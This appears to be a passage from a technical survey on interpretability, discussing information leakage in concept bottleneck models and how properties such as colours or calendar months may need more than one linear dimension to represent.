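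*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the task label. In task leakage, the score provides more information about the label than the true value does (I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)). In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept provides more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does. Leakage is therefore different from a wrong score, and Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that either can occur without the other.

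One way to test for leakage is to give each image the concept labels of another image and then train a model. The labels then contain no information about the image, so a model that still predicts the task well must be using something else. In such tests, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in a bottleneck trained without concept labels. Its classifier predicted the class from small differences in continuous scores.

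*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns the two inequalities into numerical measures, which are zero when the scores provide no extra information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies these measures to four kinds of model. Task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.108 for one with probabilistic concepts and 0.002 for ECBM. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low leakage does not mean that its concepts explain its predictions well.

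Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. A model restricted to a list of concepts that omits "scales" cannot reliably recognise reptiles. In his tests on birds, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when the list was short. He proposes allowing extra information but training the model to predict well when a user replaces all its concept scores with the true values, so that corrections still work.

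This is a reasonable defence of leakage in a classifier that people want to correct, but a weaker defence of leakage in scores meant to describe an item. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no incomplete list can fully explain a prediction, with or without leakage. That is true, but a reader can allow for a gap more easily than for a score that contains more information than its name suggests. Putting the extra information in a separate, unnamed part, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do, at least shows how much of a prediction the named scores don't explain.

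### Properties that need more than one axis

Some properties cannot fit on a single axis. Suppose the embeddings for red, green and blue are the corners of an equilateral triangle. On almost any axis, one colour falls between the other two as if it were a mixture of them, even though all three are equally far apart in the original space. In general, the means of k classes can span up to k − 1 dimensions, which is why erasing 18 parts of speech from BERT removed 17 dimensions. Huang and Hahn's division of GPT-2 into subspaces, described earlier, is further evidence that some properties need several dimensions.

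A property may also follow a curve. If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a unit circle, then on an axis from July to January, February and December both score 0.87, and March and November both score 0.5. Tilting the axis can give all twelve months different scores, but it cannot put every month next to both of its neighbours in the calendar. The residual contains the missing coordinate, so a probe that uses both the score and the residual can identify every month.

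The circle lies in a plane, so a two-dimensional subspace can capture it without loss. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a more general result, a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for smooth curved surfaces, which implies that projecting onto a modest number of random directions can approximately preserve all distances on such a surface, even if the surface lies in a space of much higher dimension. Linear projection can therefore preserve curved properties if the subspace has enough dimensions.

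But keeping the information does not make it easy to read. Neither coordinate of the circle means much by itself, and most points in the plane correspond to no month, including the centre, where the average of January and July lies. To interpret such a property, a person needs a label for the position on the curve, and that position is a nonlinear function of the coordinates.

Belrose and colleagues defend linear methods on different grounds, citing research that finds it useful to describe networks as encoding features in linear subspaces. Guerner and colleagues controlled verb number through a single direction, which supports this description for one grammatical property. But a neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds of linear erasure, so linear directions need not contain all the information about a feature. A deep model that receives the erased embeddings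 could also use the remaining information.
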